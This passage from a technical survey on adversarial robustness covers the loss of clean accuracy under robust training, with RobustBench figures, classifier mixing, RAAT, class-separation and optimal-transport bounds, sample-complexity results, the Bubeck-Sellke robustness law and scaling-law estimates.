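| Malware, 0.007 | 58% / 41% | 59% / 58% | 60% / 57% | 60% / 60% |
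| Card fraud, 0.00015 | 77% / 10% | 77% / 76% | 76% / 73% | 78% / 78% |

Robust training lowered clean accuracy by at most three points here, and often not at all. On the fraud data, changes of less than a fiftieth of a percent of a feature's range sharply reduced the ordinary forest's accuracy but hardly affected the GROOT forest's. But these perturbation budgets are small, and a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the larger class. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that this happened with some ordinary boosted trees on the fraud data. Robust Boost's clean and robust accuracy are equal on that data, so accuracy alone can't rule out the same explanation for it.

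### The accuracy gap on RobustBench

For networks, the broadest comparison comes from Bunzel, who collected all 186 robust models from RobustBench's four tracks and defined an accuracy gap for each:

gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model

The most useful comparison is with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, which Bunzel found for 90 of the models. The table gives the average accuracy loss for those 90, then the scores of the most robust model on each track under AutoAttack.

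| Track | Exact matches | Average loss of clean accuracy | Top model: clean accuracy | Top model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 9 of 20 | 4.0 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 41 of 98 | 7.9 points | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 of 30 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 10 of 38 | 14.0 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |

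Accuracy fell least when models were trained against the weakest threat, the L2 budget on CIFAR-10. At the same L∞ budget, it fell nearly twice as much with 100 classes as with ten.

For the other models, Bunzel used a related architecture as the reference, which seems to have led to an error on CIFAR-100. The top model's listed gap of 20.21 points implies that the ordinary reference network scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives that figure for the related network on CIFAR-10, but it is far too high for CIFAR-100, where a similar ordinary network scores 80.75%. Compared with that network, the top model would lose only 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points for all 38 CIFAR-100 models is therefore probably too high, and the exact matches are a better guide.

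Even matching a robust model exactly to an ordinary one doesn't remove differences in training data and recipes, which probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart was trained with an older recipe, so this is weak evidence that robust training improved accuracy.

The top CIFAR-10 score of 75.28% robust accuracy may be too high. The network that reached it uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in an already trained network's internal features. RobustBench's own list puts a different network first, with 73.71% robust accuracy, probably because the list ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, and AutoAttack overestimates the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy. Suppressing small variations could hide some of the gradient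 from AutoAttack.

The average gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary model has shrunk. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 they averaged 77.35%, and the gap was less than 14 points. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, so the scores there may no longer be the best.

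### The same network before and after

A cleaner experiment measures the same trained network before and after adversarial training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) did this in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, including ViT-B, ViT-S and Swin-B, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All the networks had zero robust accuracy before adversarial training.

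| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Loss | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.26% → 85.04% | 11.2 points | 41.16% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% → 83.09% | 11.4 points | 40.53% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% → 72.00% | 15.3 points | 35.92% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10% → 64.14% | 22.0 points | 22.58% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 80.94% → 58.82% | 22.1 points | 14.92% |

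These networks lost more accuracy than the average leaderboard model and gained much less robustness than the best ones, so the gain in robustness is evidently not a fixed proportion of the accuracy lost.

The training loss also affects the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B trained with TRADES reached 86.24% clean and 41.38% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than with adversarial training. With MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, it reached 75.91% and 44.73%. Its clean accuracy was therefore more than ten points lower than with TRADES, and its robust accuracy about 3.4 points higher.

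Wang, Ding and Wang also tried to preserve what the network had already learned. They found the roughly 5% of parameters with the largest gradients during an initial epoch of adversarial training, then updated only those. On ViT-B, this gave 41.61% robust accuracy, slightly more than training every parameter, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. They acknowledge that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains.

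### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

Some methods aim to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robust training. A method would eliminate this loss if it produced a robust model with the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one. A smaller improvement would be to raise either clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. A method that raises one and lowers the other only changes the balance between them, as changing the weight in TRADES does.

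Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine two networks that are already trained. If the ordinary network gives class i a probability of gᵢ(x) and the robust one gives it hᵢ(x), the mixed classifier picks the class with the highest value of

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

The weight α runs from 0, which uses only the ordinary network, to 1, which uses only the robust one.

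Mixing can help because the two networks are confident at different times. Take α = 0.6 and consider two photographs of dogs:

| | Ordinary network: dog / cat | Robust network: dog / cat | Mixture: dog / cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph, under attack | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.43 |
| Second photograph, unaltered | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.33 |

In the first case, the robust network has high enough confidence for its prediction to override the ordinary network's. In the second, the robust network is wrong but has low confidence, so the ordinary network's correct prediction overrides it.

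Bai and colleagues found this pattern in real CIFAR-10 networks. The robust network's top class led the runner-up by an average of 0.77 when the network was right under attack, but by 0.43 when it was wrong on unaltered images. The ordinary network's lead on unaltered images it got right was 0.98.

They also prove when the mixture is safe. The worst an attacker can do to the ordinary network is to make it give a wrong class a probability of 1 and the right class 0. The robust network can overcome this if α is at least one half and its own lead stays at or above

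(1 − α) / α

The lead would have to be 1, meaning complete certainty, at α = 0.5, 0.67 at α = 0.6, and 0.33 at α = 0.75. The argument works only with probabilities, because logits have no upper limit and an attacker could therefore make the ordinary network override the robust one at any α below 1.

In their experiment, an attack designed for the mixture reduced robust accuracy to almost zero when α was low. Robust accuracy rose quickly near α = 0.5 to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's score. Above 0.5, clean accuracy declined only gradually as α rose. The mixture therefore gives better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than a straight line between the two networks' scores, but improving one still means losing some of the other. The robust accuracy figures come from a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

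Mixing has a similar limit when robustness is certified. Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary network of 97.25% clean accuracy with a smoothed classifier, and compared the mixture with another smoothed classifier of the same clean accuracy. With one certification method, the mixture had higher certified accuracy at large radii and lower certified accuracy at small ones. With a stronger method designed for smoothed classifiers, the plain smoothed classifier could certify more inputs. Smoothed classifiers are often right by only a small margin, which is when mixing works worst.

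A later version, MixedNUTS, transforms the networks' outputs before mixing them. Its clean accuracy of 95.23% is the highest of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track, but 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model. Compared with the most robust model on the track, it gains 1.6 points of clean accuracy but gives up some robustness, which is a useful trade for someone who cares more about clean accuracy.

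### Robust Alignment

Adversarial training normally uses the same perturbation budget for every image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of varying it. They identified "boundary" images, which a network labelled correctly but mislabelled after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations on these training images hardly changed the final network's robustness, and a well-chosen perturbation size improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

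They conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary images mostly complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. Their method, RAAT, makes two changes to adversarial training. It uses a smaller, fixed budget for boundary images, and it adds a second term to the loss:

1. Make two augmented copies of a training image, for example by cropping it differently.
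2. Attack both copies.
3. Blend the two attacked copies into one image.
4. Penalise the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies.

The second term encourages the output to change smoothly between nearby images. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to label each attacked image correctly, so its output can still vary erratically between those images.

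The table gives CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a classifier to give matching outputs for two attacked copies of an image. RAAT++ combines the new ideas with a loss based on MART.

| Training method | ResNet-18: clean / robust | WideResNet-28-10: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% |
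| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 86.90% / 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% / 47.50% | 82.80% / 52.10% |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, but only by around one point or less. On ResNet-18, its lead over Cons-AT is 0.27 points of clean accuracy and 0.22 of robust accuracy, about the same size as the variation between runs. The method also still has a steep trade-off between the two measures. On the larger network, switching from RAAT to RAAT++ lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

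Wang, Ye and colleagues also rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, RAAT (58.53% clean, 25.65% robust) ranks just ahead of the 2021 method MAIL (60.74% clean, 22.44% robust). Someone who expected few attacks could reasonably prefer MAIL for its higher clean accuracy.

None of these tables includes an ordinarily trained network, so they don't show how much accuracy is still lost with adversarial training. Bunzel reports ordinary accuracy of 93.02% for ResNet-18 and 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. Adversarial training scores about 10.1 points lower on ResNet-18 and 8.5 points lower on WideResNet-28-10, though the comparison is rough because the training recipes differ. RAAT recovers 0.8 of those points on ResNet-18 and 0.05 on WideResNet-28-10.

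## Class distance, data and model size as causes of the cost

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lose about eight to ten points of clean accuracy, and changing the training loss recovers little of it. Researchers have proposed three causes: classes that overlap once an attacker can move the inputs, too little training data, and networks that are too small. More data or larger networks should reduce the drop if either is lacking, but if the classes overlap, only a smaller perturbation budget would remove it.

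### How far apart the images are

If two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, an attacker who can move each by up to ε can move both to the same point, so no classifier can be robust on both. Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the closest one with a different label. They then gave the images random labels and measured again.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest pair, true labels | Closest pair, random labels |
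|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

Every dataset passes with the true labels. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) got the same figure for CIFAR-10, 0.212, with the training and test images combined. Half of that is 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255.

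Yang and colleagues left out a few images to get these results. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once labelled as a 1 and once as a 5, so the true minimum distance between classes is zero. They removed both copies and one very noisy image, out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet they removed three pictures that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. This seems reasonable, because the duplicates are labelling errors and removing so few images could barely change a network's accuracy. But the minimum distance depends entirely on the closest pair, so the minimums in the table apply to the datasets after cleaning.

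A finite sample also can't prove that whole classes are separated, as the example with 10,000 weak features showed. Adding images can only reduce the smallest distance between classes, and nobody knows how small it would get. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if close pairs exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets.

A bigger problem is that MNIST and CIFAR-10 also pass the test with random labels, which no classifier can predict on new images better than by guessing. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest image with a different label is almost the same for true labels (0.479) as for random ones (0.476), because images in a space of 3,072 dimensions are far apart whatever their classes. The measurements therefore rule out one kind of overlap, in which an attacker can turn one known image into another, but they don't show that an accurate and robust classifier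 exists for new images.

### The best possible classifier on a sample

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, gives a more detailed answer than the closest pair. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used it to calculate the lowest error that any classifier could have under attack. For a sample with equal numbers of images from two classes, the method works like this:

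1. Link each image to every image of the other class within 2ε of it.
2. Pair up as many linked images as possible, using each image only once.
3. Count one unavoidable mistake for each pair.

If a program can form 10 such pairs from 100 cat images and 100 dog images, every classifier makes at least 10 mistakes on the 200 images under attack, an error rate of at least 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches this limit.

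With 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, the limit under L∞ stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. The closest images from different classes in this sample must therefore have been about 0.4 apart. The smallest distance depends heavily on the sample, since it is only 0.212 across all ten classes and 50,000 images.

Under L2, the gap between the limit and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the budget grew. The classes in CIFAR-10 were further apart than those in MNIST, yet robust training stopped working at a much smaller budget on CIFAR-10 (1.5, against 3.8 on MNIST). If overlap between classes were the main obstacle, MNIST should have been the harder dataset.

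*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) points out that a limit of zero on a sample may be too optimistic for the whole distribution. It therefore also calculates limits for a smoothed version of the data, which replaces each image with a Gaussian distribution.

Pairing can also miss mistakes when there are more than two classes. If an attacker can move three images of three different classes to the same point, a classifier gets at least two of them wrong, but pairing counts only one mistake. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that handles many classes at once. The number of possible groups of images grows very quickly with the number of classes, but the paper shows that a program can safely ignore the largest groups.

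### Perturbations that change what people see

These calculations all use images from a dataset, but people can also label new images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes to MNIST images that stay within the perturbation budget but alter which digit people see. Their program takes an image, searches for the closest image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and makes the original as similar to it as the budget allows. They also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered images.

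| Changes allowed | Images that people saw as a different digit |
|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3, MNIST passes the separation test because its closest pair of different digits is 0.737 apart, more than the required 0.6. But an attacker with that budget can still turn about one digit in five into another. The dataset contains only centred and straightened digits, so it leaves out many images that people would still recognise as digits.

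When a change to an image alters its correct label, a network that resists the change gives the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the images altered by a program, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the change has made that label wrong.

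The robust networks in this study still classified 99% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, so this overlap doesn't explain a loss of clean accuracy on that dataset. The conflicting images never appear in the test set, so misclassifying them doesn't lower test accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 at its usual budget of 8/255, the best evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their 2024 network is at the top of RobustBench's list, with 73.71% robust accuracy. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, counting both ordinary mistakes and those caused by AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.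 By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Those images can account for at most 7.3 of the roughly 20 points of its boundary error. Overlap therefore matters at the standard budget, but most of the network's boundary error must have another cause.

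The figure of 727 is uncertain. Only three people took part, and they knew the research. They also misread some of the unaltered versions, so some images were hard to read to begin with. AutoAttack is designed to fool the network rather than people, so an attacker who tried to change what people see could probably make more images invalid, judging by the hand-made digits.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

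If a network does much better on its training images than on new ones, it has overfitted, and more data usually helps. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a large gap of this kind in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Under attack, the network classified almost every training image correctly, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

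They then asked how many examples a robust classifier needs on a simple problem. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of d features follows a normal distribution with a mean of y times some fixed number and a standard deviation of σ. The fixed numbers are about 1 in size, and σ is proportional to the fourth root of d. A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy of 99% under L∞, the number of examples needed, n, satisfies

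c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no training method does noticeably better than guessing under attack. For a fixed budget, a hundred times as many features call for roughly ten times as many examples. Bhagoji and colleagues later calculated the exact minimum error for any number of examples, which removes the gap of log d between the limits.

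An example with 10,000 features shows where the extra demand comes from. Each feature has a mean of y, the class label, and a standard deviation of 5, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. A linear classifier sets each feature's weight to the average of y times that feature over the training examples.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
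| 4 | almost 100% | about 30% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

The ideal weights are all 1. With one training example, each weight is off by about 5, and many have the wrong sign. When the classifier adds up the features of a new input, these errors mostly cancel out. But an attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so every error makes the attack more effective. Training on more examples makes the weights more accurate, which weakens the attack.

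The classes in this example are far enough apart for near-perfect accuracy with or without an attack, so the low robust accuracy comes only from a lack of data. The problem is much simpler than recognising photographs, though, and the gap depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounded each feature needed only one example. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. This may be why MNIST networks became robust years before CIFAR-10 networks.

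### How correct extra examples can reduce accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues' result explains low robust accuracy, but not why robust training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues used a staircase-shaped regression problem to offer an explanation that depends on samples being small. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and described it as a case where adversarial training overfits badly when there are few examples.

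A simplified example shows how robust training can reduce accuracy when training data is limited. Suppose that for inputs near each whole number from 0 to 10, the correct output is that whole number. A program that fits the smoothest possible curve to training examples at 0, 1 and 2 finds a straight line, which is also correct at every whole number from 3 to 10. Robust training adds slightly shifted copies of the examples, such as inputs of 1.9 and 2.1 with the correct output of 2. To fit these, the curve has to flatten near 0, 1 and 2. It is almost flat as it leaves the last training example, and it is badly wrong at 10. The added examples are all correct, and a curve exists that is correct everywhere, but the program needs examples near the larger numbers to find it.

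Here accuracy falls even though the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and the drop disappears with more examples. If the classes overlapped, some loss would remain even with unlimited data.

Yang and colleagues found signs of overfitting in real networks too. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images and 83.5% on test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. They then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a higher weight on stability, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% while clean accuracy hardly changed. Adding dropout changed neither the data nor the budget,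 so at least part of the accuracy loss came from overfitting.

### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

The shortage of data can be far more severe than in Schmidt and colleagues' example. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that for any number of training examples, n, there is a family of two-class problems with these properties:

- For every problem in the family, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.
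- A simple training method always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every training method produces classifiers with less than 51% robust accuracy, on average over the family.

Each input has a list of large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A secret rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the tiny feature has the same sign as the label. The family contains every possible rule.

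A classifier that reads only the sign of the tiny feature is always right on unaltered inputs. But an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to rely on the large features. Someone who knew the secret rule could classify every input correctly from those, since a small perturbation can't change the sign of a large feature. A training program, however, learns the rule only for the combinations it has seen, and for any other combination both labels are equally likely.

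For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses 22 large features. These have about 4.2 million (2²²) combinations, and the training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Under attack, the best possible program is right on that 1.2% and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 50.6%.

The theorem shows that robust learning can be impossible even when accurate learning is easy and a robust classifier exists. It is less informative about photographs, because it averages over every possible rule, and nearly all of these have no more structure than a list of coin flips. It also can't separate a lack of data from a lack of computing power because, as Prach and Lampert note, a program that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential computation to use them. Li, Jin and colleagues used a very similar construction to argue that networks may be too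 small.

Prach and Lampert also give an upper limit on the number of training examples needed. If inputs have d values between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at an L∞ budget of δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at half that budget. For CIFAR-10-sized images and a δ of 0.1, that is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros. Robust learning from a realistic number of images is therefore possible only if real images have far more structure than this guarantee assumes.

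To find out whether CIFAR-10 resembles their construction, Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Without the first 512, only about 2% of the variation remains, and a person would see very little. An ordinary network trained on these remaining components still reached about 85% test accuracy, while one trained on the first 16 components alone, which hold 72% of the variation, reached only 43%. When they removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary training gave 86% clean accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy.

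CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that predict the label well but that a robust classifier can't use. This supports Tsipras and colleagues' argument about fragile features as much as the data explanation. The two explanations differ on whether a network with enough examples could do equally well from the stronger patterns.

### What more training images gained

Prach and Lampert tested the effect of data by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained longer on smaller subsets so that every network got the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255 by about five points. Extra computation on the same images helped much less. The networks could fit the full training set with almost perfect certified accuracy, even at a budget of 1, so they were large enough for the data they had.

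Labelled photographs are expensive, but robust training can also use unlabelled ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training, in which an ordinary network first labels the extra images and a second network then trains on all the images with perturbations added. The ordinary network's labels are mostly right because nobody has attacked the images yet. When Yang and colleagues tried the method without any extra images, one setting gave 85.1% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% for adversarial training. Without unlabelled data, the method mostly shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

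Image generators can supply almost unlimited examples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of generated CIFAR-10 images, usually mixed with the real ones:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 79 million parameters, mostly generated images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Generated images only | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| The largest network, 500 million training samples | 93.68% | 73.71% |

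For comparison, TRADES without generated images gave a WideResNet-28-10 85.35% clean and 51.88% robust accuracy in tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues. The smallest network in the table is only about twice that size, but its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher and its robust accuracy 20 points higher. Training recipes and the amount of computation also differ, so the data may not explain the whole gain. Still, both accuracies rose by far more than any change to the loss has achieved. This could not happen if there were a fixed conflict between them, unless the earlier networks were far from the limit it sets.

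### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to change its output gradually. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on how steep a model must be if it fits its training data very closely. For n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p parameters, the limit is roughly

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

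A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples, but about nd to fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant near 1, where d is the input dimension. This Lipschitz constant uses L2 distance and covers all inputs, not just those near one image. The full formula also includes a factor for how closely the model fits the data, and it leaves out logarithmic factors.

The law makes three assumptions:

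- **A well-behaved model.** A small change to the parameters makes only a small change to the output, and no parameter is enormous.
- **Noisy labels.** Part of each label is unpredictable, and the model fits the training labels more closely than anyone could without memorising some of this noise.
- **Isoperimetry.** On most inputs, any smooth function is close to its average value. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2cL²), where c is a constant.

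The last assumption holds for Gaussian data and for points on a sphere, and it becomes very strong when the data has many dimensions. With 784 dimensions, c = 1 and L = 5, the function differs from its average by 1 or more on at most about one input in three million.

The proof uses this fact. Suppose the labels are random, half of them +1 and half −1. A smooth function is almost constant on most inputs, so it can be close to only one of these values there. The chance that it fits all n examples is around exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

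*The Price of Robustness* (2026) examines why the proof needs isoperimetry. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require that assumption, but it gives a weaker bound than isoperimetry does whenever the Lipschitz constant is below √(d/c). The moderately smooth functions in this range are the ones that matter for robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer ways, so Bubeck and Sellke use an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. Multiplying this by the number of images gives a predicted requirement of about 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is rough but much closer to these results than the tens of thousands of parameters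 needed for an ordinary fit.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. ImageNet networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The paper suggests that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks are too small.

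The ImageNet estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative. They cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the estimate to 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. However, they warn that such measurements may be too low for their purpose. The usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training images, which would reduce the estimate by another factor of ten.

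The law doesn't imply that a larger network will be more robust. It gives only a minimum steepness, and a trained network may be steeper. It also concerns the fit to the training data, not robust accuracy on new images. More training examples help the network to generalise, but they also raise the number of parameters needed. The limit doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts memorising noise.

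### Scaling up adversarial training

To separate the effects of data and model size, an experimenter has to vary both. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of this kind:

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the images, so better images reduce the loss even when D stays the same.

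With good images, the best way to use more computation was to increase the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for their datasets. The 2023 record of 70.69% robust accuracy came from a network with 267 million parameters. With the same computation, a 79-million-parameter network scored almost one percentage point higher because it trained on more images. In that case, both data and network size limited robust accuracy, but data limited it more.

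The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. The highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's 2026 list is 75.28%. Getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

This prediction warrants caution because it extends a billion times beyond the measurements. Two versions of the formula give values of 0.48 and 0.52 for E, and a new architecture or training method could change all the constants. Zhang and Evans's earlier estimate of the ceiling, about 82%, came from a completely different method and assumed at least 8% clean error.

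Bartoldson and colleagues think the ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Human performance on these attacks partly supports this explanation. Assuming people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. But the formula's E term covers everything that more data and parameters can't fix, including the weaknesses of this type of network and of adversarial training itself. The formula doesn't separate these weaknesses from the effect of overlapping classes, and the close match could be partly a coincidence.

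For language models, increasing size alone does not reliably improve robustness, but it seems to make robust training more efficient. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each adversarial example, although each round of training takes more computation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the computation needed to bring the GCG attack's success rate on Pythia text classifiers below about 10%. It counts only models whose clean accuracy stays within two points of its starting value. No spam classifier of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack that tries random tokens.
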